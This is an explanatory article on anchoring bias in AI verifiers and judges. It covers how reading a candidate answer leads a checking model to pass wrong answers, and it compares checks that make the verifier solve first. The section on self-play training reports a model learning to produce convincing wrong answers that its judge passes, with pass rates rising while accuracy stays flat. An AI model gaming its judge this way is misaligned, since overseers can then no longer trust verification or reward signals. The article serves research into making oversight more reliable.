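# How Seeing a Proposed Answer Biases the AI Model That Checks It

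## What a verifier is shown and what anchoring means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write far more than people can check, so developers often have one model check another's answers. The checking model is called the *verifier*, or judge, and the answer it checks is the *candidate*. The verifier may be given the candidate with or without the reasoning behind it, and it either decides whether the candidate is correct or gives it a score.

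A verifier usually reads the candidate answer before working on the question itself. Experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, have found that this can bias the verifier toward the candidate, strongly enough that it accepts a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly when working alone. Researchers call this bias anchoring, after a similar effect in people. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with one correct answer, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and much of it comes from small models.

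### Where models check answers

Grading is the most familiar use of a verifier. MT-Bench and G-Eval, two standard ways of scoring what chatbots write, use a language model as the grader. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, point out that people who use such systems often assume each judgment is independent of earlier ones.

During training, the verdict is used as a reward. The model being trained writes several responses to a problem, a checker scores each one 1 or 0, and an update makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The checker can be a simple program or another language model. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in this kind of reward and note that the update amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

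A verifier can also choose among several attempts at the same problem. In best-of-N selection, a model makes N attempts and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The choice matters because a model that fails once often succeeds on another try. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), choosing perfectly among all the attempts behind the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for AI agents, would solve 98.9% of the tasks. What the verifier sees varies by system. The method in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) samples four solutions and shows the verifier one worked solution for each distinct answer. It withholds how many of the four reached each answer, so that count can't influence the verdict.

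In teams of agents, verifiers review work in progress. The theoretical-physics system in *Solver Agent* (2026) has two. One receives only a single step of a calculation and the earlier steps it depends on. The other receives the entire record, including the proposed final answer, and works back from that answer to the problem statement. Both have their own instructions and computing tools, so they need not rely on the calculations under review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes several precautions of this kind. The reviewer may have no access to the conversation that produced the work, have no memory of earlier review rounds, not be subordinate to the author, or run on a different underlying model. It may also not be given the original requirements. A reviewer can meet all these conditions and still read the proposed answer before forming a view.

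### Five ways to arrange the check

Suppose a price of 100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The rise takes it to 120, and 20% of 120 is 24, so the correct final price is 96. The candidate answer is 100, based on the claim that the two changes cancel.

In *shown-candidate checking*, the verifier reads the question and the candidate answer together and gives a verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement to compare 37 models. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, wrote out some reasoning, and finished with "correct" or "incorrect". The candidate's working can expose the error, which here is missing that the second 20% applies to 120, and finding one bad step may take less effort than solving the whole problem. But the verifier never has to write down its own answer, 96, so it can accept the candidate just because the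 word "cancel" sounds plausible.

A *recompute prompt* leaves the same text in the same order and adds an instruction to work the problem out independently. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) instructed the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject when uncertain. The difference from plain shown-candidate checking can be small, since Zhou's ordinary grading prompt already told the judge to "solve the problem independently". With either prompt, the system has no recorded answer to hold the verifier to. The verifier may have calculated 96, or it may have retraced the candidate's steps and arrived at 100 again.

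*Commit-first checking* requires that record. The candidate stays in the prompt, but the verifier must write "My answer: 96" before it makes any comparison, and the system accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. Here they do not, so 100 fails. Part of the protection comes from the matching rule, because a verifier that has written 96 cannot then talk itself into accepting 100. Zhou found that a small judge accepted 72% of wrong answers under the recompute prompt and 1% under commit-first. However, a language model processes its whole prompt before it writes anything, so it has already read the 100 when it writes "My answer". Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, found that answers committed under these conditions often differ from the ones the same model gives alone. In their version, the reviewer then compared the two answers and chose between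 them, rather than having a matching rule decide.

In *blind solving*, the verifier receives only the question, so the candidate cannot affect its answer. Here the verifier answers 96, and a separate step, which for numbers can be an ordinary program, compares that with the candidate answer of 100 and rejects the candidate. A wrong candidate gets through only if the verifier makes the same mistake on its own, which is quite possible with a trap as common as this one.

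With a *reference answer*, the verifier is given the question, the candidate and an answer to compare the candidate against. If the reference is 96, the verifier only has to decide whether 100 and 96 are the same answer. That is easy here, but comparisons can be harder elsewhere, and a crude checker can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. How far the verdict can be trusted now depends on where the reference came from. *Grading the Graders* (2026) distinguishes a known-correct answer, which can certify the result, from another language model's answer, which is "external but not independent" because both models can go wrong in the same way. A second model might also treat the changes as cancelling and give 100 as its reference, which would match the wrong candidate. When the verifier wrote the reference itself in an earlier call, the method is called *self-reference*. It is similar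 to blind solving, except that the model also does the comparing.

All but the first two of these need something definite to compare. For work such as an agent's actions on a computer, *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2026) proposes a looser version of commit-first checking. The model describes what good behaviour would generally look like before it evaluates what the agent did.

### Counting the errors

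A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. The table below scales one of Zhou's measurements to 100 candidates, rounded to whole answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test set and then judged its own answers by shown-candidate checking. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning while it answered so that it would make plenty of errors.

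| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidates | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Wrong candidates | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| All candidates | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, 20 of 21, or 0.96 before the counts are rounded. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, 51 of 79, or 0.65. The verifier's *discrimination* is the first rate minus the second, 0.31. A verifier that accepts everything has both rates at 1, so its discrimination is zero. One that flips a coin also has a discrimination of zero on average, because its verdict doesn't depend on whether the candidate is right.

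The verifier accepted about 72% of the model's answers, but only 21% were right, so the pass rate is a poor estimate of the model's accuracy. Acceptance is also weak evidence that any single answer is right, since only 20 of the 71 accepted candidates (28%) are. Lu and colleagues call the difference between that share and the solver's own accuracy the verifier gain. It estimates how much accuracy a system would gain by drawing new answers until the verifier accepted one, which here is about seven percentage points.

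*Solve accuracy* is the share of problems the verifier answers correctly when it works alone. Zhou reports 93% for Qwen3-4B. The model therefore accepted dozens of wrong answers to problems, most of which it could solve alone.

Gupta and Joshi, who call discrimination by its statistical name, the Youden index, show that it sets the strength of the learning signal in training when a checker's errors are random. At 0.5 the signal is half as strong as with a perfect checker, at zero there is no signal, and below zero training moves the model in the wrong direction. They also report typical figures for two kinds of checker on a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a discrimination of 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives 0.50. The survey describes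 the lean toward acceptance as common among model-based verifiers, but cites an exception, a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

### Anchoring in people and in verifiers

The term comes from psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work: students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers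 in ascending order gave 512. (The product is 40,320.)

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran an experiment on AI judges similar to the 1974 wheel experiment. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included an attempt number and a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from the range below 4, the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores barely changed. Unlike the 1974 participants, who watched the wheel spin, the judges had no way to know that the number was random and had some reason to take it seriously. In a closer look at a few models, the size of the prior score made little difference once a failing score was present. The effect therefore looks more like a reaction to an earlier failure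 than a pull toward a particular value.

A candidate answer is further still from a wheel of fortune. A capable model is right more often than chance, so its answer is evidence, and a verifier that takes it into account is not making a mistake. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, note that a model which always defers inherits every error of its source, while one that always resists gives up the benefit of having a source at all. They take Bayes' rule as the standard for how far a candidate should move a rational reader. Let *r* be the probability that the source is right, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that take this particular value. On seeing the candidate, the reader should multiply the odds in its favour, against any one alternative, by

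r / ((1 − r) × w).

If the source is right 80% of the time and half of its wrong answers to the price problem are 100, the multiplier for 100 over 96 is 8. For a value that turns up in only one wrong answer in a hundred, it would be 400. So a candidate of 100 deserves some weight but not much, because 100 is just what a careless solver would write. A verifier that has worked the sum and is nearly certain of 96 can take the candidate into account and still reject it. (When it should give way instead depends on how reliable its own answer is.)

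Anchoring is influence beyond that allowance. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, nine models all gave too little weight to what they had favoured before seeing the outside answer. A rational reader would keep its earlier odds in full, a weight of 1, but the models' weights lay between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.5, odds of 100 to 1 for the answer 96 shrink to 10 to 1, even before counting the outside answer's own influence.

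In practice, a verifier is at fault when it accepts wrong answers more often than its own ability and the candidate's reliability justify. In Zhou's data, these two factors explain little of the 65% false-positive rate in the table. A verifier that solved each problem independently and accepted only matching answers would accept a wrong candidate only when it made the same error, so its false-positive rate would be at most about 7%. And only 21% of the candidates were right, although the prompt did not tell the judge this. Anchoring may not account for all of the excess, because Zhou limited the judge's written output to 256 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room to work through a problem.

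Zhang and Shrestha give an example in which anchoring is visible in the reviewing model's written work. The question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only as far as 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, answered 11. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote down the correct limit of 31 but copied the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

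Anchoring doesn't explain every wrong acceptance, because the verifier may be unable to solve the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, hiding the candidate answer and having the model solve each question again corrected only 13.9% of the errors on questions with two possible answers and 7.3% on open-ended ones.

Three other biases are easy to confuse with anchoring. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt, often the first, so swapping two answers can change the verdict. Sycophancy is deference to an opinion the user has stated. None of the three explains Qwen3-8B's 10 on the divisor question, because there was only one solution, a different model wrote it, and no user stated an opinion.

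## How often wrong answers pass when the verifier can see them

A verifier that reads a question and a candidate answer together usually accepts too many answers. Researchers have found this in school mathematics, multiple-choice exams, feedback on students' code and questions about medical images. The excess varies widely with the task, the verifier and the model that wrote the answer. The cause is harder to establish, because a verifier can pass a wrong answer for several reasons besides anchoring.

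### Accepting more answers than are right

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models judge answers on 21 tasks. The tasks came from GSM8K and two variants of it, 14 subjects of the multiple-choice exam MMLU Pro, and chat conversations that people had rated. In the chat tasks, the candidate answer was another model's verdict on which of two replies was better. Three models, mostly weaker than the judges, wrote the candidates. Each judge was instructed to solve the question independently first, so this was a recompute prompt rather than the barest form of shown-candidate checking.

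On average, every judge marked more answers correct than actually were. Across GSM8K, MMLU Pro and a set of chat-based writing tasks, the excess ranged from 11.4 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 21.8 for Mistral Large 2. On the remaining tasks, the judges' average excess was 4.7 to 16.4 points. The excess varied more by task than by judge. It was 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, 11 to 22 on MMLU Pro, and 23 to 36 on the writing tasks.

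The GSM8K figures look reassuring, but the excess depends on how many candidates are wrong to begin with. If a share θ of the candidates is right, it follows from a formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that

excess = (1 − θ) × false-positive rate − θ × (1 − true-positive rate).

For the 100 GSM8K candidates in the earlier table, the excess is 51 wrong acceptances minus 1 wrong rejection, or 50 points. If 95% of the candidates had been right, a judge that accepted everything would have had an excess of only 5 points. A small excess on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the judge catches errors.

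*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured the two error rates separately. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each model then classified all the feedback as valid or invalid. The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels for the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge exactly at those limits has a discrimination of 0.21. Overall accuracy can look high despite this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid and a judge that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

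Training verifiers and repeating their checks can greatly reduce how often wrong answers pass. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes and checks proofs for olympiad mathematics. Two specially trained verifiers each judge a proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if all 16 judgments are favourable. It accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs in a test set. When 14 favourable judgments were enough, the rate rose to 17%, so much of the protection came from requiring unanimity.

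### Misjudging problems the verifier can solve

A judge may pass a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem itself, so Lin and colleagues also had each judge answer the questions alone. Even judges that had solved a question did not reliably reject wrong answers to it. Their scores on wrong candidates were between 46% and 75% on MMLU Pro, and none was higher than 44% on the writing tasks. Scores that combine right and wrong candidates can overstate how much solving the question helps. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score (which combines precision with the true-positive rate) of 89% on questions it had solved and 33% on the others. But the questions a judge can solve tend to be easy ones, where the candidate is usually right too, and a judge that tends to accept answers does well on right candidates whether or not it can solve the question.

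To separate the judge's knowledge from this effect, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. They recorded three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the judge solved it alone (G), whether it judged the candidate correctly (J), and whether the candidate was right (A). G and J can rise and fall together merely because both are more often "yes" when the candidate is right. The partial correlation measures how closely they still go together when A stays the same, roughly as if one compared right candidates only with other right candidates, and wrong ones only with other wrong ones. The formula is

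r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)].

If solving and judging correlate at 0.3, and each correlates with the candidate's correctness at 0.5, their partial correlation controlling for correctness is only 0.07, so nearly all of the apparent link between them comes from the candidate's correctness.

The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. Even a judge that always worked out its own answer and compared it with the candidate would score below 1, because a judge whose own answer is wrong still rejects any wrong candidate that differs from it. But when the judges received their own earlier answers as references, 22 of the 33 correlations exceeded 0.5, so this limit doesn't explain the low figures. The GSM8K correlations deserve less weight because most judges solve nearly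 every question in that dataset, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured the mismatch more directly. Their models solved problems alone and, separately, chose the better of two responses to the same problems. On problems they had solved, the models chose wrongly in 14.9% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. (The detailed results give a slightly wider range, from 13.9% to 37.3%.) Sun and colleagues call this failure rate the solve-to-judge gap.

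In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solved this correctly on its own. It then judged two responses to the same problem. The first halved the 4 instead of doubling it, reached the point (2, 2) and answered 4. The second answered 10. The model praised the first response for "appropriately adjusting the coordinates" and rejected the second, whose derivation matched its own.

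The table below gives the gap for two ordinary Qwen models and for two similarly sized versions trained further on long worked reasoning. MATH contains competition problems with open answers, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options.

| Share of solved problems judged wrongly | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.7% | 33.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.1% | 15.3% | 47.2% |
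| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.5% | 25.3% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.8% | 6.9% | 24.5% |

This gap is the most suggestive sign that the text of a solution sways the model judging it. The model has solved the problem itself, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its errors when it judges other people's working. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was no better at judging pairs whose problems it had solved, getting 66.3% of them right compared with 66.8% of all pairs.

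The gap still isn't proof. Some of the "solved" problems were lucky guesses, particularly on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32% and guessing alone would give 25%. A model that could solve 9% of the problems and guessed on the rest would get that score, and about seven in ten of its right answers would be luck. The instructions also changed between the two runs. The judging prompt for this model included instructions to begin by comparing the responses and to consider helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, but no instruction to solve the problem. Finally, the judge saw both a right and a wrong answer, so a bias toward whatever it has read would favor both. Something else, such as a more persuasive explanation or a place at the top of the prompt, must lead it to choose the wrong one.

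### How difficulty and authorship change what gets through

In *Variation in Verification*, a separate study from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models write and check answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate over 64 attempts each.

Verifiers accepted more correct answers as problems got easier, but their success at catching wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. This is probably because a verifier sometimes works out its own answer, even when it can see the candidate, and compares the two, and its own answer is more often wrong on hard problems. In one case, GPT-4o got 1/5 on a probability problem whose answer is 1/3 and rejected a correct candidate.

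Wrong answers were more likely to pass when a stronger model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every answer-writing model had got wrong at least once, so the gap is not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems.

This limits what a verifier can add to a strong system. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Filtering helped the strongest answering models much less, and for them, replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o made little difference.

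In one example, Qwen2.5-72B checked two models' wrong answers to the same problem, rejecting one and accepting the other. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (probability 25/36) or both pick 2 (1/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly, but then also counted the odd sums and answered 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, but its solution was otherwise consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd.

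Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the verifier can solve the problem but lets a convincing wrong solution pass. But Llama's faulty solution had already set out the right cases, and the verifier may have taken 13/18 from that list instead of finding it independently. If so, it followed the solution it was shown both times, reaching the right answer once and the wrong answer once.

### Checking one's own answers

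The stronger author in that example came from a different company than the verifier. A further problem arises when a model checks its own answers or those of a closely related model. Lu and colleagues found that the verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest when they checked those of unrelated models.

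As models' solve accuracy rose, they accepted more of their own wrong answers and more of those from related models, while their false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers fell slightly. Further training in reasoning had a similar effect. In the Qwen3 family, it raised solve accuracy by 35.4% on average and improved the models' checking of unrelated models' answers, but it also made them more likely to accept their own errors. One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving, so any error that remains has already passed one check by the same model. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 1–2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

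Lu and colleagues used a text-comparison model to score how alike two models' solutions were. They found that, even between different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. But unrelated verifiers may do better partly because the models they check are weaker. A strong verifier will usually be stronger than the average model from another family, and weaker models' errors are easier to catch.

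*Verification Mirage* controlled for that difference in its study of medical images. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote them. The analysis adjusted for how permissive each verifier was and how easily each model's errors passed. The odds of acceptance were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the verifier was judging its own error. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

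### What could explain the wrong acceptances

There are four possible reasons why a verifier approves a wrong answer it has seen. It may share the author's error, so that it would have given the same wrong answer on its own. It may have a general habit of saying "correct". It may reason too little before giving its verdict. Or seeing the proposed answer may stop it from reaching a different answer it would otherwise have given, which is anchoring. Several of these can apply at once, and their importance differs between tasks.

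Most of the known errors in the medical-image results of *Verification Mirage* were shared errors, since 79.0% of them recurred in the same or a compatible form when the candidate answer was hidden. Seeing the candidate can't explain the wrong answer in those cases. In school mathematics, by contrast, Qwen3-4B, the model in the earlier table, could solve most of the problems whose wrong answers it accepted. Shared errors also don't easily explain the solve-to-judge gap on MATH, because the models had already found the right answers there.

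Choosing a verifier from another company reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Running the same verifier again helps even less against a shared error. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own chance of acceptance. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all wrong answers. If each wrong answer has a 50% chance of passing each check, only 3% survive five checks. If half of them always pass and the other half never do, 50% survive any number of checks. Repeated checks can therefore distinguish stable errors from random ones, but not shared errors from anchoring, because an answer that misleads the verifier every time it is shown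 also passes every check.

The high acceptance rates in Jain and colleagues suggest that judges have a general tendency to accept what they are shown. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, so the judges were missing much the same items. *SLMJury* (2026) found a weaker tendency among its three best small judges, where 60–65% of all errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. When researchers in the medical-image study swapped each image for a similar one from the same dataset, 66.4% of the wrong acceptances remained, as did a similar share (70.4%) of the right ones. Verdicts that change so little with the evidence seem to reflect a default of accepting, although a similar image may sometimes support the same answer.

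A uniform habit can't be the full explanation, however. It would let all wrong answers through at about the same rate, but Qwen2.5-72B's rate varied from 32% to 83% depending on the author. It also can't produce the solve-to-judge gap, because a judge choosing between two responses can't call both correct. The habit isn't universal either. In Jain and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share among the 14 models, though it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

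More reasoning helps, most clearly in mathematics. In the table above, the versions trained on long reasoning cut the MATH gap from 33.7% to 15.3% at the smaller size and from 25.3% to 6.9% at the larger. On GPQA, the smaller version did no better than the ordinary model. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the other verifiers, these caught more errors as problems became easier, as one would expect if a verifier uses its own ability. But they also caught fewer errors when a stronger model had written the answer.

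How the verifier uses its reasoning seems to matter, as well as how much it reasons. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before judging, and rewarded both a right solution and a right verdict. Its gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict lowered the gap to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. The model had to learn to use its solution as well as write a good one. A transcript in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* shows how a written check can still fail. In the problem, a girl is paid for mowing a lawn only after her first four times, but the wrong solution counts pay for every time. The verifier copied the clause about the first four times word for word, then recorded that the solution matched it.

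Anchoring fits the cases that the other explanations don't cover, in which a verifier can solve the problem and writes out its reasoning but still adopts the candidate's mistake. The primes example and the lawn-mowing transcript both look like this, but single cases can't show how common it is. The larger studies compare solving with judging, which changes the instructions as well as the text shown to the verifier, so they can't isolate the candidate's effect. To isolate it, the verifier has to write its own answer twice under the same instructions, once with the candidate in the prompt and once without.

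## Making the verifier solve first

The natural remedy for anchoring is to have the verifier work out its own answer before it judges the candidate. A recompute prompt only tells the verifier to do this, while commit-first checking and blind solving enforce that order. In the main comparisons so far, these two procedures have worked better than the prompt, but the largest measured difference is probably due in part to how much room each verifier had to reason.

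### Judges that copied the mistake

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues noticed the problem as early as 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they had GPT-4 read a question and two answers from weaker models and pick the better answer. In one question, a man buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. One model had answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 said $295 was correct, explaining that 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When the researchers gave it only the question, it answered $280.

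The first attempt was a recompute prompt, which told GPT-4 to solve the question independently, step by step, and then compare both proposed answers with its own. This did not always work. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The condition holds for x between −15 and 5, so the integers run from −14 to 4 and there are 19 of them. One model had answered 19 with no working. The other had worked through the two cases correctly but miscounted the integers as 20. GPT-4's solution repeated this working almost word for word, including the 20, and GPT-4 then rejected the right answer, even though it had answered 19 when solving the question alone.

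Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 answer the question in a separate call, without seeing the two candidate answers, and put its answer into the judging prompt as a reference, a method called self-reference. They compared the three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 judgments per prompt. They counted a failure when GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

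| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default comparison | 14 of 20 |
| Solve step by step first, with both answers in view | 6 of 20 |
| Compare with GPT-4's own separate answer | 3 of 20 |

The separate answer did best, but most of the improvement came with the instruction to solve first, which removed eight failures. The separate answer removed three more, which could easily be chance on ten questions. The default prompt also listed depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, while the other two listed only correctness and helpfulness, so some of the drop from 14 may come from asking GPT-4 to judge something different. The inequality question is better evidence about order than the counts, because GPT-4 had the instruction and the space to work but still reproduced an error that it didn't make when solving the question alone.

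### Training a model to please its judge

Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) measured the effect of order on a larger scale. The experiments begin with self-play, in which one model writes answers, judges them, and learns from its own verdicts.

In each of the main experiment's two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and then scored every answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Zhou paired passing and failing answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the passing one. The model scored the answers without seeing the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure the results on the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K test set.

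Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of right answers stayed near 0.20. At the final rates, at least 74 of every 80 wrong answers passed. The judge's discrimination fell from 0.31 before training to 0.06, so by the end a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Training reinforced whatever the judge accepted, and convincing wrong answers were easier to produce than right ones, so this didn't require any intent to deceive.

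Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted many of the same wrong answers. Zhou used a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that passed an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel passed 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55% in its strictest run. The toughest single judge passed 57% in that run, so requiring the other two to agree lowered the rate by only two points. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have passed 47%.

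Training with the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that had no role in the training, also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%. All of these judges read the candidate answer and scored it, and Zhou concluded that replacing them or adding more would not fix the problem as long as they worked that way.

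### Changing the order of work

Zhou then kept Qwen3-4B as the judge and varied how it checked the wrong answers that self-play had produced. The table shows the share of these answers that the judge accepted under each procedure.

| What the judge did | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the candidate with the ordinary prompt | 89% (average of three runs) | 128 |
| Scored it with an added recompute instruction | 71.9% | 128 |
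| Wrote its own answer first, with the candidate in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem without the candidate | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The recompute instruction may have helped a little, although a single run is hard to compare with an average of three. Commit-first checking nearly eliminated the wrong acceptances. The judge's committed answer was right 97% of the time, even though most of the candidates it was given were wrong.

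Blind solving gave almost the same result on the full test set, and the judge also accepted 97% of the right answers. Its discrimination was 0.96 both before and after the second round of self-play, while the ordinary judge got worse during that round. When the judge works alone, it solves 93% of the problems and gets 7% wrong. Its false-positive rate was well below 7% because its wrong answers seldom matched the candidates' wrong answers. It accepted more than 93% of the right candidates because the candidates tended to be right on the easier problems.

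Another model family gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B had a discrimination of 0.08 when it scored the candidates directly. When it had to commit to its own answer first, its discrimination averaged 0.91 over three runs, and it accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

Zhou takes this as evidence that whether the judge has to produce its own answer matters more than whether it can see the candidate. If so, developers could conveniently leave the candidate in the prompt. But the claim is stronger than the data support, because a visible candidate can still influence the answer the judge commits to, as it evidently did when GPT-4 solved the inequality question. Qwen3-4B may have resisted this influence because grade-school problems are easy for it.

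### Blind solving as a reward

If the candidate's text can't affect the verdict, training should not reward more convincing text. Zhou tested this by repeating the self-play with the verdict from blind solving as the reward instead of the judge's score. Over three runs of two rounds each, blind solving accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge's score as the reward, the false-positive rate on the same questions had risen from 65% to 89%.

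The reliable reward stopped the training from going wrong, but two short rounds of training did not improve the model's accuracy. Accuracy also stayed flat in a control where Zhou used the true answer key as the reward, so the verifier was not the reason the model failed to improve.

A second set of runs used Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of the five runs, with no real change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Zhou then replaced Gemma's verdict with blind solving by Qwen3-4B in three of the runs, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. The pass rate in one of those three had not risen under the ordinary reward, so blind solving could have prevented a rise in only two.

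A more direct comparison used the answers from those two runs. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it read and scored them. When it first solved the problems without seeing the answers, then accepted only those that matched its own, it accepted 0.5% and 1.0% of the wrong ones, or one or two out of roughly 200.

### Smaller gains on code

GSM8K answers are single numbers, but most useful work has more complex output, so Zhou tried commit-first checking on programs, using best-of-N selection instead of training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A judge scored the programs, the system kept the highest-scoring one for each problem, and hidden tests showed whether it worked.

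Selecting from many candidates magnifies a judge's errors. Suppose all 16 programs for a problem are wrong and the judge has a 10% chance of accepting each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Zhou measured the gap between the share of selected programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, this gap grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.59 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

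Two correct programs can look nothing alike, so the judge couldn't score a candidate by checking for an exact match with its own solution. Instead, it committed to a sketch of an algorithm before scoring the candidates. In a control condition, it had to write a complete, runnable program.

| Judge | Gap when scoring directly | Gap after committing to a sketch | Gap after committing to a full program |
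|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.23 | 0.20 |

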